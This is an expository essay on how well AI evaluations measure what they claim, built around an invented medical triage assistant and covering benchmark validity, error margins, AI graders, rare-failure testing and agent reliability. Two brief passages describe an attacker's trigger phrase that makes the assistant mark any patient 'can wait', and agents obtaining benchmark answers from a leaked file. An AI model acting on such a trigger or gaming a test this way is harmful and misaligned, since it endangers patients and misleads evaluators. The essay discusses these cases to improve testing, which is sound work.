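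If the triage vendor claims that its assistant "knows its limits", the regulator can reply that the vendor tested 400 written cases, so the result supports a claim only about written cases of that kind. Salaudeen and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to state which claims its evaluations support, and why, before deployment in a field such as healthcare.

The framework has no rule for combining good evidence on one kind of validity with poor evidence on another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts three of the five kinds and classes a claim as speculative if the evidence on any of the three is insufficient. A regulator could apply the same rule to the triage assistant, so that a well-made set of cases would not make up for a missing check against real errors.

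### What reviews of existing benchmarks found

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often researchers do this work. They began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search, screening by an AI model and review by 29 experts narrowed these to 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark.

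About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark measured, but 48% of those definitions were contested. Counting the papers that gave no definition, about 59% of the benchmarks lacked an agreed one. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took their items only from data that was easy to obtain, and another 27% did so in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of using convenient data with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

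About 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. That figure is probably generous, because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also approximate, because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found similar weaknesses. Only 38% grounded their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. A pass/fail rate was the main or only result in 79%. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. A pass/fail triage test that ignored degrees of harm would count delayed treatment for a heart attack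 and for a broken arm as equal failures.

Yu and colleagues also describe how researchers building safety benchmarks first replace "safety" with a set of prompts, then replace the system's behaviour on those prompts with a number. Nobody has shown, for example, that halving a toxicity score halves the harm to users. Yu and colleagues' counts come from manual coding, and they advise readers to treat the counts as trends.

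Benchmarks remain influential despite their weak validity. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that developers keep using them because benchmarks are built into how the field competes and nobody has yet offered a better alternative.

Reading papers can show that evidence is missing, but not whether the benchmarks work. To test that, Desai, Truong and colleagues (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety properties such as bias. They excluded eight benchmarks that had formatting problems or barely separated the models, grouped the rest by the property each was supposed to measure, and compared how each pair ranked the models. If the benchmarks work, two bias benchmarks should produce similar rankings, and a bias benchmark and a reasoning benchmark should agree less.

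The safety benchmarks often failed the first of these checks. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks meant to measure the same property were frequently close to zero or negative. A buyer could get a reassuring or a worrying result for the same model, depending on which bias benchmark the vendor picked.

The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem and mostly didn't distinguish one capability from another. Rankings on knowledge benchmarks agreed with rankings on reasoning benchmarks about as well as rankings on different reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other. Only the summarisation benchmarks produced distinct rankings.

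The scoring method also influenced the rankings. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format (such as multiple choice, or free text graded by an AI model) predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as testing the same concept did. If the regulator's two tests of "unsure" both used multiple choice, they might agree for that reason alone.

Desai and colleagues also found a benchmark that may measure the wrong property. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a gender stereotype or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning benchmarks than with their results on other bias benchmarks.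 The difference in average correlation was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a commercial model, so customers may mistake a measure of reasoning for evidence of fairness.

Weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs that need not rise and fall together. "Bias" may likewise cover several unrelated behaviours, in which case researchers should name and measure them separately or explain why they belong in one total.

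Strong agreement is ambiguous too. In a school with pupils of all ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Among AI models, size could play the role of age. Kearns (2025), a co-author of the 445-benchmark review, addresses this problem statistically in a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Psychologists use factor models to infer a few hidden abilities from the correlations among many test scores. Kearns argues that when researchers apply factor models to AI benchmarks, the "ability" they extract is often little more than model size. Computer scientists, by contrast, account for size when predicting performance but ignore measurement error.

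Kearns combines the two approaches in a statistical model where an AI system's size influences its capabilities, its capabilities influence its benchmark scores, and each score contains some error. This model fitted data from a public leaderboard better than a standard factor model did. It also predicted performance on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the size-based approach. The method needs results from many AI systems of known size, so it suits research on broad capabilities better than a regulator's decision about one hospital product.

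### Safety scores that follow capability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues reported that many safety benchmarks ranked models in much the same order as a general capability score. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which the researchers called "safetywashing".

Desai and colleagues found in 2026 that this still applies to part of safety testing. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. Some of these correlations were negative, as more capable models tended to rank lower on the privacy and unsafe behaviour benchmarks.

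Tests of refusal and over-refusal did better. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, and researchers introduced benchmarks for it because a model that declines too much can still score well on a test of refusal alone. Models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on over-refusal, as those researchers would have expected. The over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench agreed far more closely with other over-refusal tests than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

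The "unsure" score can reasonably overlap with capability, since a triage assistant that understands notes better may also be better at recognising that an important fact is missing. But if the score only repeats the comprehension score, the regulator learns nothing new from it. The regulator can check this by comparing assistants with similar comprehension scores. If their "unsure" scores still differ, and the differences predict which assistants make more dangerous errors, the test is worth keeping.

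### Whether psychology's methods work on machines

Wallach and colleagues think that social scientists already have most of the methods AI evaluators need, and that evaluators have rarely used them. The BBQ result supports the first claim, since a decades-old method exposed a problem in a benchmark that companies rely on. The reviews support the second. Researchers have also begun to apply these methods to AI graders. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) examines a test in which one AI model assesses others on nine cognitive dimensions. It starts from the established lesson that a test based on a sound concept may still not work.

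Psychology's own record is a reason not to expect too much from its methods. The blog post *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) argues that it is still unclear what a measure has to achieve to count as having construct validity. A regulator who borrows the methods will face the same uncertainty.

A more basic objection is that properties found in people may not exist in machines. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people". *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that a test can have high construct validity for humans and still be invalid outside the population it was designed for. Kearns cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted a model's results. If changing the names alters the model's score, the problem is measuring something besides arithmetic, even if it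 works well for schoolchildren.

When an experienced nurse says "I'm not sure", colleagues take it as a sign that the nurse may be wrong. The vendor of the invented assistant could make it add the same words to every piece of advice by changing one line of its instructions, without changing its error rate. The regulator would therefore learn little about this product from a test of candour that worked well on nurses.

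This is a good argument against giving AI systems human tests and reading the scores in the usual way, which Wallach and colleagues also warn against. It is a weaker argument against the methods, because they can reveal that a human category doesn't fit. The failure to separate knowledge from reasoning may be an example, unless model size explains it. Over-refusal, by contrast, is a property researchers defined for AI systems, and its benchmarks passed the checks.

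AI evaluation still lacks a theory of how its constructs connect to one another and to things people can observe. Psychologists call a map of these connections a nomological network, and Salaudeen and colleagues say that an explicit one is vital for AI constructs but does not exist yet. Cronbach and Meehl compare the growth of a construct to the history of the thermometer. People first accepted the thermometer because its readings roughly matched what felt hot, and came to trust it more than touch because its readings were more regular. Physicists later explained why mercury expands with heat.

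A regulator could start with a small set of predictions. If the assistant detects unclear cases, deleting a decisive blood-pressure reading should make it mark the case "unsure", and restoring the reading should remove the marking. Adding spelling mistakes or making the note more polite should not change the marking. The assistant should also state lower percentages for cases it marks "unsure". If several of these predictions failed, the regulator would have good reason to doubt that the assistant detects unclear cases at all.

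### Counting outcomes instead

Some researchers would skip constructs and count outcomes instead. The idea predates AI evaluation. Cronbach and Meehl quote the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who wrote that claiming a test measures anything beyond its criterion is "pure speculation". Salaudeen and colleagues take a milder version from the testing specialists Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen. If olympiad scores reliably predict results in college algebra, people can use them for that purpose, even while experts disagree about what "mathematical reasoning" is. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* also prioritizes prediction.

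This view is largely right for the central claim about the triage assistant. The regulator wants to know how often the assistant marks a patient who needs urgent care as "can wait". If the hospitals can count those cases, nobody has to decide whether the assistant is humble or honest.

But the count also depends on a definition, because somebody has to judge afterwards which patients needed a doctor within 30 minutes. Hospital admission is an easy substitute, but a full hospital admits fewer people, and some patients need urgent treatment and then go home. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also requires outcome measures to have construct validity, and warns against convenient ones such as speed. For example, an assistant could shorten the average wait while the sickest patients waited longer.

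Counting also works only for situations that have already occurred. Cronbach and Meehl note that test users often have to make predictions about new situations, for which nobody has yet measured a correlation. The regulator faces this problem whenever the vendor releases a new version or another hospital wants to buy the product. If "unsure" scores have tracked dangerous errors across several earlier versions, a sharp drop in the next version's score is a reason to hold it back before it advises on any patient. If they haven't, the regulator can drop the test and rely on the count.

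## Running enough tests and stating the error

Suppose the invented triage assistant answers 450 of 500 written cases correctly, a score of 90%. The regulator needs to know how far that score might be from the assistant's true accuracy.

### The margin around a score

Think of the 500 cases as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, and let p be the share of the pool that the assistant would get right. A single case scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a result of this kind has a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent results add up, so the number of correct answers in n cases has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n, to turn it into a share, divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true share:

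*√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/500) ≈ 0.013*

The standard error is thus about 1.3 percentage points. Roughly 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true score, so the regulator can report a score of 90% with a 95% confidence interval of ±2.6 points, or 87.4% to 92.6%. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many test cases.

Suppose a rival assistant scores 92%. If each vendor used its own 500 cases, the standard error of the difference is √(1.34² + 1.21²), or about 1.8 points. The rival leads by 2 points with a range of ±3.5 points, so it could be anywhere from 1.5 points worse to 5.5 points better. A hospital that paid extra for the rival on this evidence might be paying for a lead that was due to chance.

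Running both assistants on the same 500 cases can show which is better, because only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose the rival alone is right on 14 cases and the first assistant alone is right on 4. The lead is still 10 cases, or 2 points, but its standard error is now √(14 + 4 − 10²/500)/500, or about 0.8 points. The range runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points, so the rival probably is better. If they differ on 70 cases instead, split 40 to 30, the margin of error is ±3.3 points, and using the same cases has hardly reduced it. The regulator needs the case-by-case results to do this calculation, and vendors' brochures seldom include them.

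These ranges are too narrow if the cases aren't independent. Test writers often save effort by describing one patient in several ways. If the 500 cases are 100 patients described five times each, an assistant that misjudges one description of a patient will tend to misjudge the others. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each cluster (here, each patient) and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the variance triples. The standard error grows to 2.3 points and the range to ±4.6 points, so the 500 cases give the same precision as about 167 independent ones.

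### Repeated runs and reworded notes

The assistant may also mark the same patient differently on two occasions. Generative AI samples its output from a probabilistic model, and by default that output is not guaranteed to be correct, as Dobriban (2025) explains in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*. Developers can often set the "temperature", which controls how random the sampling is, to zero. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the output can still change because of rounding in the arithmetic and the number of other requests the server is handling.

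Repeating the test reduces this variation, but not the uncertainty from the choice of cases. Suppose the assistant always gets 440 of the 500 cases right, always gets 40 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time. It still averages 90%. Its score on these 500 cases varies by about ±0.9 points from run to run, and averaging ten runs cuts that to ±0.3. But when the score is used to estimate accuracy on the larger pool of cases, ten runs reduce the margin of error only from ±2.6 points to ±2.5, because most of the uncertainty comes from which patients were in the test.

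In February 2026, NIST published statistical guidance as AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It separates accuracy on a benchmark's own items from accuracy on the wider population of similar items. Evaluators often confuse different measures of performance or leave out the uncertainty, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. A vendor who runs one fixed test a hundred times can truthfully report a tiny error for accuracy on that test's items, which a buyer may mistake for the error on the wider population.

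The guidance recommends generalised linear mixed models. In a simple version, each AI system has an ability and each item has a difficulty, and together they set the probability p of a correct answer:

*ln(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty*

The evaluator estimates the systems' abilities and the items' difficulties from all the answers at once, treating the items as a sample from a population. The fitted model shows how much of the variation comes from the items and how much from repeated runs. The difficulty estimates can also help find faulty items. If strong systems fail an item that weak ones pass, for instance, somebody should check the answer key.

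Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do* describes an analysis of 22 leading models on three well-known tests. One was GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Even by the simple formula, a score of 90% on 198 questions has a margin of error of about ±4 points, which is wider than many of the gaps companies advertise. More elaborate statistical models can extract more information from the same answers, but only if their assumptions hold, and they can't turn questions chosen for convenience into a random sample.

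The assistant's answers can also vary with wording. One nurse writes "chest tightness since breakfast" and another "c/o tight chest, onset 0800", and the assistant may mark the first note "see now" and the second "can wait". A test with a single wording per patient doesn't measure this variation. The regulator could have several nurses write up each patient and treat each patient's notes as a cluster when calculating the error. The vendor should also fix its own instructions to the model before the test, since picking the best of twenty versions afterwards would inflate the score.

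### When an AI model marks the answers

Expert graders are expensive, so evaluators often use an AI model to mark the answers. The model's mistakes don't cancel out, and when bad answers are rare, those mistakes can affect the result more than the bad answers do.

Suppose an AI grader catches 95% of bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If f is the true share of bad answers, the grader flags this share of all answers:

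*0.95f + 0.02(1 − f) = 0.02 + 0.93f*

Suppose a grader flags 95% of bad answers and 2% of good ones. If it flags 3% of all answers, the share that are actually bad is f = (0.03 − 0.02)/0.93, or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 answers, it has flagged 300, of which only about 102 are bad. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

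The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the two error rates. Evaluators might have estimated the 2% by having nurses check 500 good answers, which gives a range of about 0.8% to 3.2%. At 0.8%, the corrected failure rate would be 2.3%. Above 3%, the corrected rate would be negative, because the grader would be producing more false flags than the total number of flags observed. It is often cheaper to have people recheck everything the grader flagged, plus a random sample of what it passed.

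Simple agreement between graders is poor evidence that they grade well. If two graders each pass 95% of answers at random, they agree on 90.5% of them. Researchers therefore use statistics that subtract the agreement expected by chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no such statistic. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so 26 of 55 doesn't estimate how common the omission is across the field.

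Caban argues that errors also compound across the stages of an evaluation. In the paper's example, writing the tasks loses 30% of the "valid signal", simulating the users loses 20% and grading loses 25%, which leaves at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%. The paper cites evidence of problems at each stage. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in one benchmark, and agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which AI model played the customer.

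Caban rightly calls the multiplication a heuristic, because "valid signal" has no unit and Caban could not put a number on the grading stage for any of the benchmarks examined. Also, not every error destroys information. The regulator in the example above could correct for a known error. Still, agreement among graders means little if the simulated customers don't behave like real ones, because the graders are then agreeing about unrealistic conversations. Caban proposes a minimum chance-corrected agreement of 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system goes into use.

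### Showing that failures are rare

The claim about the invented assistant allows at most 1 wrong marking per 1,000 patients marked "can wait". Finding no errors in 500 such patients wouldn't show that the assistant meets this limit, because an assistant with twice the allowed error rate would still have a 37% chance of making no errors.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent patients produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance has to be 5% or less when p is at the limit. Taking logarithms gives the number of patients needed:

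*(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)*

Dividing 3 by p gives a quick approximation. The table also shows how long the test would take in a department where the assistant marks 120 patients a day as "can wait".

| Limit to show | Patients needed, with no failures | Time in one department |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 25 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 months |
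| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 68 years |

If the assistant fails even once, the calculation no longer applies, though the claim may still hold. Showing a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 patients with one failure and about 6,300 with two.

A larger test that allows a few failures can be fairer to a good vendor than a smaller test that allows none, with no extra risk to patients. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 patients, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 patients, which would fail it on a test that allows no failures. If the regulator instead allows up to two failures in 6,300 patients, the same assistant passes 97% of the time, while an assistant right at the limit still passes only 5% of the time.

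The regulator has to choose the number of patients and the number of permitted failures before testing, and it has to know about every attempt. An assistant exactly at the limit passes one test in twenty by luck, so a vendor that ran the test 14 times without telling the regulator would have a better than even chance of passing at least once.

Imperfect graders are a bigger problem here than with ordinary scores. The AI grader that wrongly flags 2% of good answers would raise about 60 false alarms in 2,995 faultless cases, and people would have to review every alarm. Since it also misses 5% of bad answers, the test would need about 3,150 cases instead of 2,995.

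### Where counting runs out

For some products, even a test that is short by these standards would take too long to be practical. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

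That assumes perfect driving. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so a few million miles without a failure would be enough to study them. Companies have since built up safety records, but RAND asked what anyone could show before the cars went on sale.

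Software engineers had faced this problem decades earlier. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered aircraft software that should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this standard would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testers running one copy would wait more than a million years for a failure, and that with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

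Butler and Finelli also looked at a shortcut called reliability growth modelling, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which describes how evidence should change a person's beliefs. They imagined an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. For that observer, the probability that the program survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An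 observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first watch the program run that long without failing, and better statistics can't replace that evidence.

A program might well be this reliable, and neither paper shows otherwise, but nobody would know until many copies had run for a very long time. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that they never set a fixed limit on what can be demonstrated, although people often quote them as setting it at 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

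Testing faster than real use is more practical for the triage assistant than for an aeroplane. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could verify a one-in-a-billion requirement in 16 days if the program received only one input a month in real use and each test took a tenth of a second. A computer could likewise run the invented assistant on millions of written cases. But Littlewood and Strigini warned in 2011 that easy simulation shifts the doubt to the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether an answer is right. Nobody has an oracle for determining which of three million imaginary patients would have needed a doctor within 30 minutes.

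### Adversaries and identical copies

All these calculations treat the next case as a random draw from the same pool as the test cases, but an attacker doesn't choose cases at random. For example, an odd phrase in a referral letter might make the invented assistant mark any patient "can wait", and might appear by chance in one letter in ten million. A test on 29,956 ordinary letters would almost certainly miss the phrase, so the assistant could meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. Anyone who discovered the phrase could still make the assistant fail every time by adding it to a letter.

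The failure rate under attack depends on the attacker's skill and persistence, which a sample of ordinary patients doesn't measure. A red team can report how many hours it spent and what it found. If it finds nothing, that result covers only the methods it tried, and a new trick published the next day can make the result obsolete.

Identical copies of an assistant cause a different problem because they share the same blind spots, while the thousands of nurses in a hundred hospitals have different ones. If the assistant misreads the early signs of a new infection, it will do so in every hospital in the same week. The failure rate averaged over ten years might still be 1 in 1,000, but the harm would arrive all at once, and a test completed before the infection appeared would not have revealed the problem. Testing ten copies on the same 500 cases also doesn't provide ten times the evidence,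 because the 5,000 answers still cover only 500 patients.

A second copy of an AI assistant is also a poor check on the first. If two nurses each miss 1 urgent patient in 100 and their errors are independent, they will both miss the same patient about once in 10,000. Two copies of an assistant reading the same note will tend to miss the same patients, so together they may still miss nearly 1 in 100.

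Using different programs helps, but by less than the multiplication suggests. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Part of the reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails on an input, it is a sign that the input is difficult and the next version may fail too. An unusual heart attack that one AI model misses is probably also hard for a second model from another company to recognize.

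Showing that two programs fail independently is as hard as showing that one program almost never fails. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would still probably show no joint failures, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

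### Measuring the reliability of agents

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet apply this definition to AI agents in general. The definition requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of incoming tasks and a limit on the conditions. An agent may reach the right result unsafely, and it may meet web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance. The definition does work for the claim about the invented triage assistant, because the assistant's job is narrow enough to specify all three.

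For agents, the researchers instead use twelve measures of behaviour, in four groups. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used the 26 of its 50 tasks with no known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time.

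The scores below come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. They run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Measure | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Similar cost and time | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
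| | Accuracy kept when formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when instructions change wording | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration: stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination: more confidence in successes than in failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score, which combines both | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Mildness of the harm when an agent breaks a rule | 0.39–0.88 |

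Outcome consistency for a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, all successes or all failures score 1, and three successes score 0.04. An agent can therefore be consistent by always failing. The least accurate agent, which succeeded on 16.7% of tasks, scored 0.80, higher than most of the other agents. The formula also slightly overstates the consistency of erratic agents, because five runs can't split evenly. An agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss would average 0.2 rather than 0.

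Predictability matters most for a product like the triage assistant, which marks answers as "unsure". Recent models have clearly improved in calibration, which means estimating how often they succeed overall. They haven't reliably improved in discrimination, which means telling which tasks they will fail. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeded on 80% of tasks but scored 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.5 is chance. A nurse who checked only this agent's least confident answers would find only slightly more errors than by checking the same number at random.

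The agents usually handled broken tools well, but rewording an instruction could reduce their accuracy by up to a quarter. Agents built on larger models were often no more consistent than those built on smaller ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only slightly while accuracy has risen sharply. Whether the improvement in reliability looks slight depends on the scale. Their overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and most agents already scored near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, which leaves little room for the average to rise. The overall score ranges from 0.69 for the lowest-ranked agent to 0.87 for the highest, so the highest-ranked agent's shortfall from a perfect score is less than half that of the lowest. The evidence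 on individual measures, such as discrimination, is more convincing than the overall trend.

The tests are also small. With 26 tasks, a τ-bench score of 80% has a margin of error of about ±15 points if repeated runs mostly agree, so small differences between scores could be due to chance. The researchers used one software set-up per benchmark, and an AI model judged whether agents broke the safety rules.

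The project also had mistakes that no standard error would reveal, because a standard error covers only chance variation. An early version of the consistency formula gave zero to every task on which an agent's results varied at all, until four outside readers noticed. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file that contained them and from copies online, and they blocked both routes.

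The same group told NIST in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026) that benchmark evaluations measure accuracy almost exclusively. Most of them could add repeated runs and reworded prompts at little extra cost. How much reliability an agent needs depends on whether anyone checks its work. According to Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone.

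### What other evidence can add to counting

The RAND calculation assumes that people know nothing about a car except its mileage. A safety researcher in the System Safety mailing list's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. It is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had.

A regulator can calculate this with Bayesian statistics. Suppose each version of the invented assistant is either good, failing once in 10,000 patients, or bad, failing 20 times in 10,000. A good version has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 patients without a failure, and a bad one has a 14% chance. If the regulator starts by assuming that good and bad are equally likely, a test of 1,000 patients with no failures raises the probability that the version is good from 50% to 87%.

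A good record from earlier versions can justify a higher starting probability that the new version is good. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard rule under which, after n successes in n attempts, the probability of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If eight earlier versions all turned out to be good, the starting probability is 90%, and the same 1,000 patients without a failure raise it to 98%. Most of that confidence comes from the earlier versions, so it is justified only if the new version resembles them, and Littlewood and Strigini note that software engineers have no accepted measure of similarity. If the vendor has replaced the underlying model, the eight successes may be weak evidence about the new version.

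Confidence that a system will fail only very rarely depends almost entirely on prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a program that should have an even chance of running a million hours without failing but can be tested for only a thousand. The test barely changes anyone's opinion, so the owner has to believe before testing that the program meets the target.

Stress testing comes from physical engineering. If a bridge holds twice its maximum load, engineers can be confident it will hold ordinary traffic. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this reasoning seldom works for software, because software often has no single quantity like load and can fail on one particular combination of inputs while handling others that look harder. For example, an assistant that handles a note full of spelling mistakes may still fail on a tidy one.

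Testers can still estimate a failure rate with fewer tests by choosing difficult cases, if they know how common those cases are. Suppose 2% of the patients whom the assistant marks "can wait" are over 80 with vague symptoms. Testing 299 such patients without a failure shows that the failure rate in this group is at most 1 in 100, which would add at most 0.2 per 1,000 to the overall rate. A random sample would need nearly 15,000 patients to include that many from the group. This method can't help with a dangerous group that nobody has thought of.

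Arguments from design are meant to rule out a failure altogether. The vendor could add a few lines of ordinary code that mark every patient with very low blood pressure "see now", whatever the AI model suggests. An engineer can inspect those lines, or even prove mathematically that they do what they should, without counting any patients. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. For example, the rule could miss a patient with very low blood pressure if the nurse typed the reading incorrectly.

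Designers can also build a system so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidance cited by Littlewood and Strigini told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs better protection has to add a separate safety mechanism. For the triage assistant, the nurse's final decision serves as that mechanism, provided the nurse notices errors.

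Aviation authorities set no numerical failure rate in their software guidance because they judged that no available method could estimate one with enough confidence. They relied on good development practice instead. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing can set an upper bound on dangerous failures, though not one low enough for aircraft. But Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice provides far less assurance than such systems need. Nearly twenty years later, they still found little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices work.

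Strigini (2025) points out in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive safety analyses are also often wrong. For very low failure rates, the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the figure claimed. Suppose an analysis puts the failure rate at one in a billion uses, but there is a 1% chance that it is wrong and the system really fails once in 10,000 uses. A regulator should then expect about one failure in a million uses. That is a thousand times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

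## Checking test results against what happens in use

Suppose the hypothetical triage assistant has passed a large test on written cases, and an outside statistician has found no mistake in the analysis. The regulator still doesn't know how the assistant will do in a working emergency department, where nurses type in a hurry and patients leave things out. A test result has external validity if it holds outside the test. It has predictive validity if systems that score higher go on to do better in use. Establishing either requires comparing scores with outcomes in use, and testing on more written cases can't replace that comparison.

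The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world. In one study it cites, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

### Four ways to check a score

In a silent trial, the assistant runs on real patients but nobody sees its advice. Nurses decide as usual, and doctors later judge which patients needed urgent care. Four departments would produce about 480 "can wait" markings a day, enough to collect 6,300 in two weeks. That would support the claim of 1 failure in 1,000 if no more than two of those patients turned out to be urgent. The notes and the mix of patients are real, and the assistant can't harm anyone. The follow-up takes the most work. At five minutes per patient, doctors would spend 525 hours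 reading records, and some patients will have gone home and left no record of what happened next.

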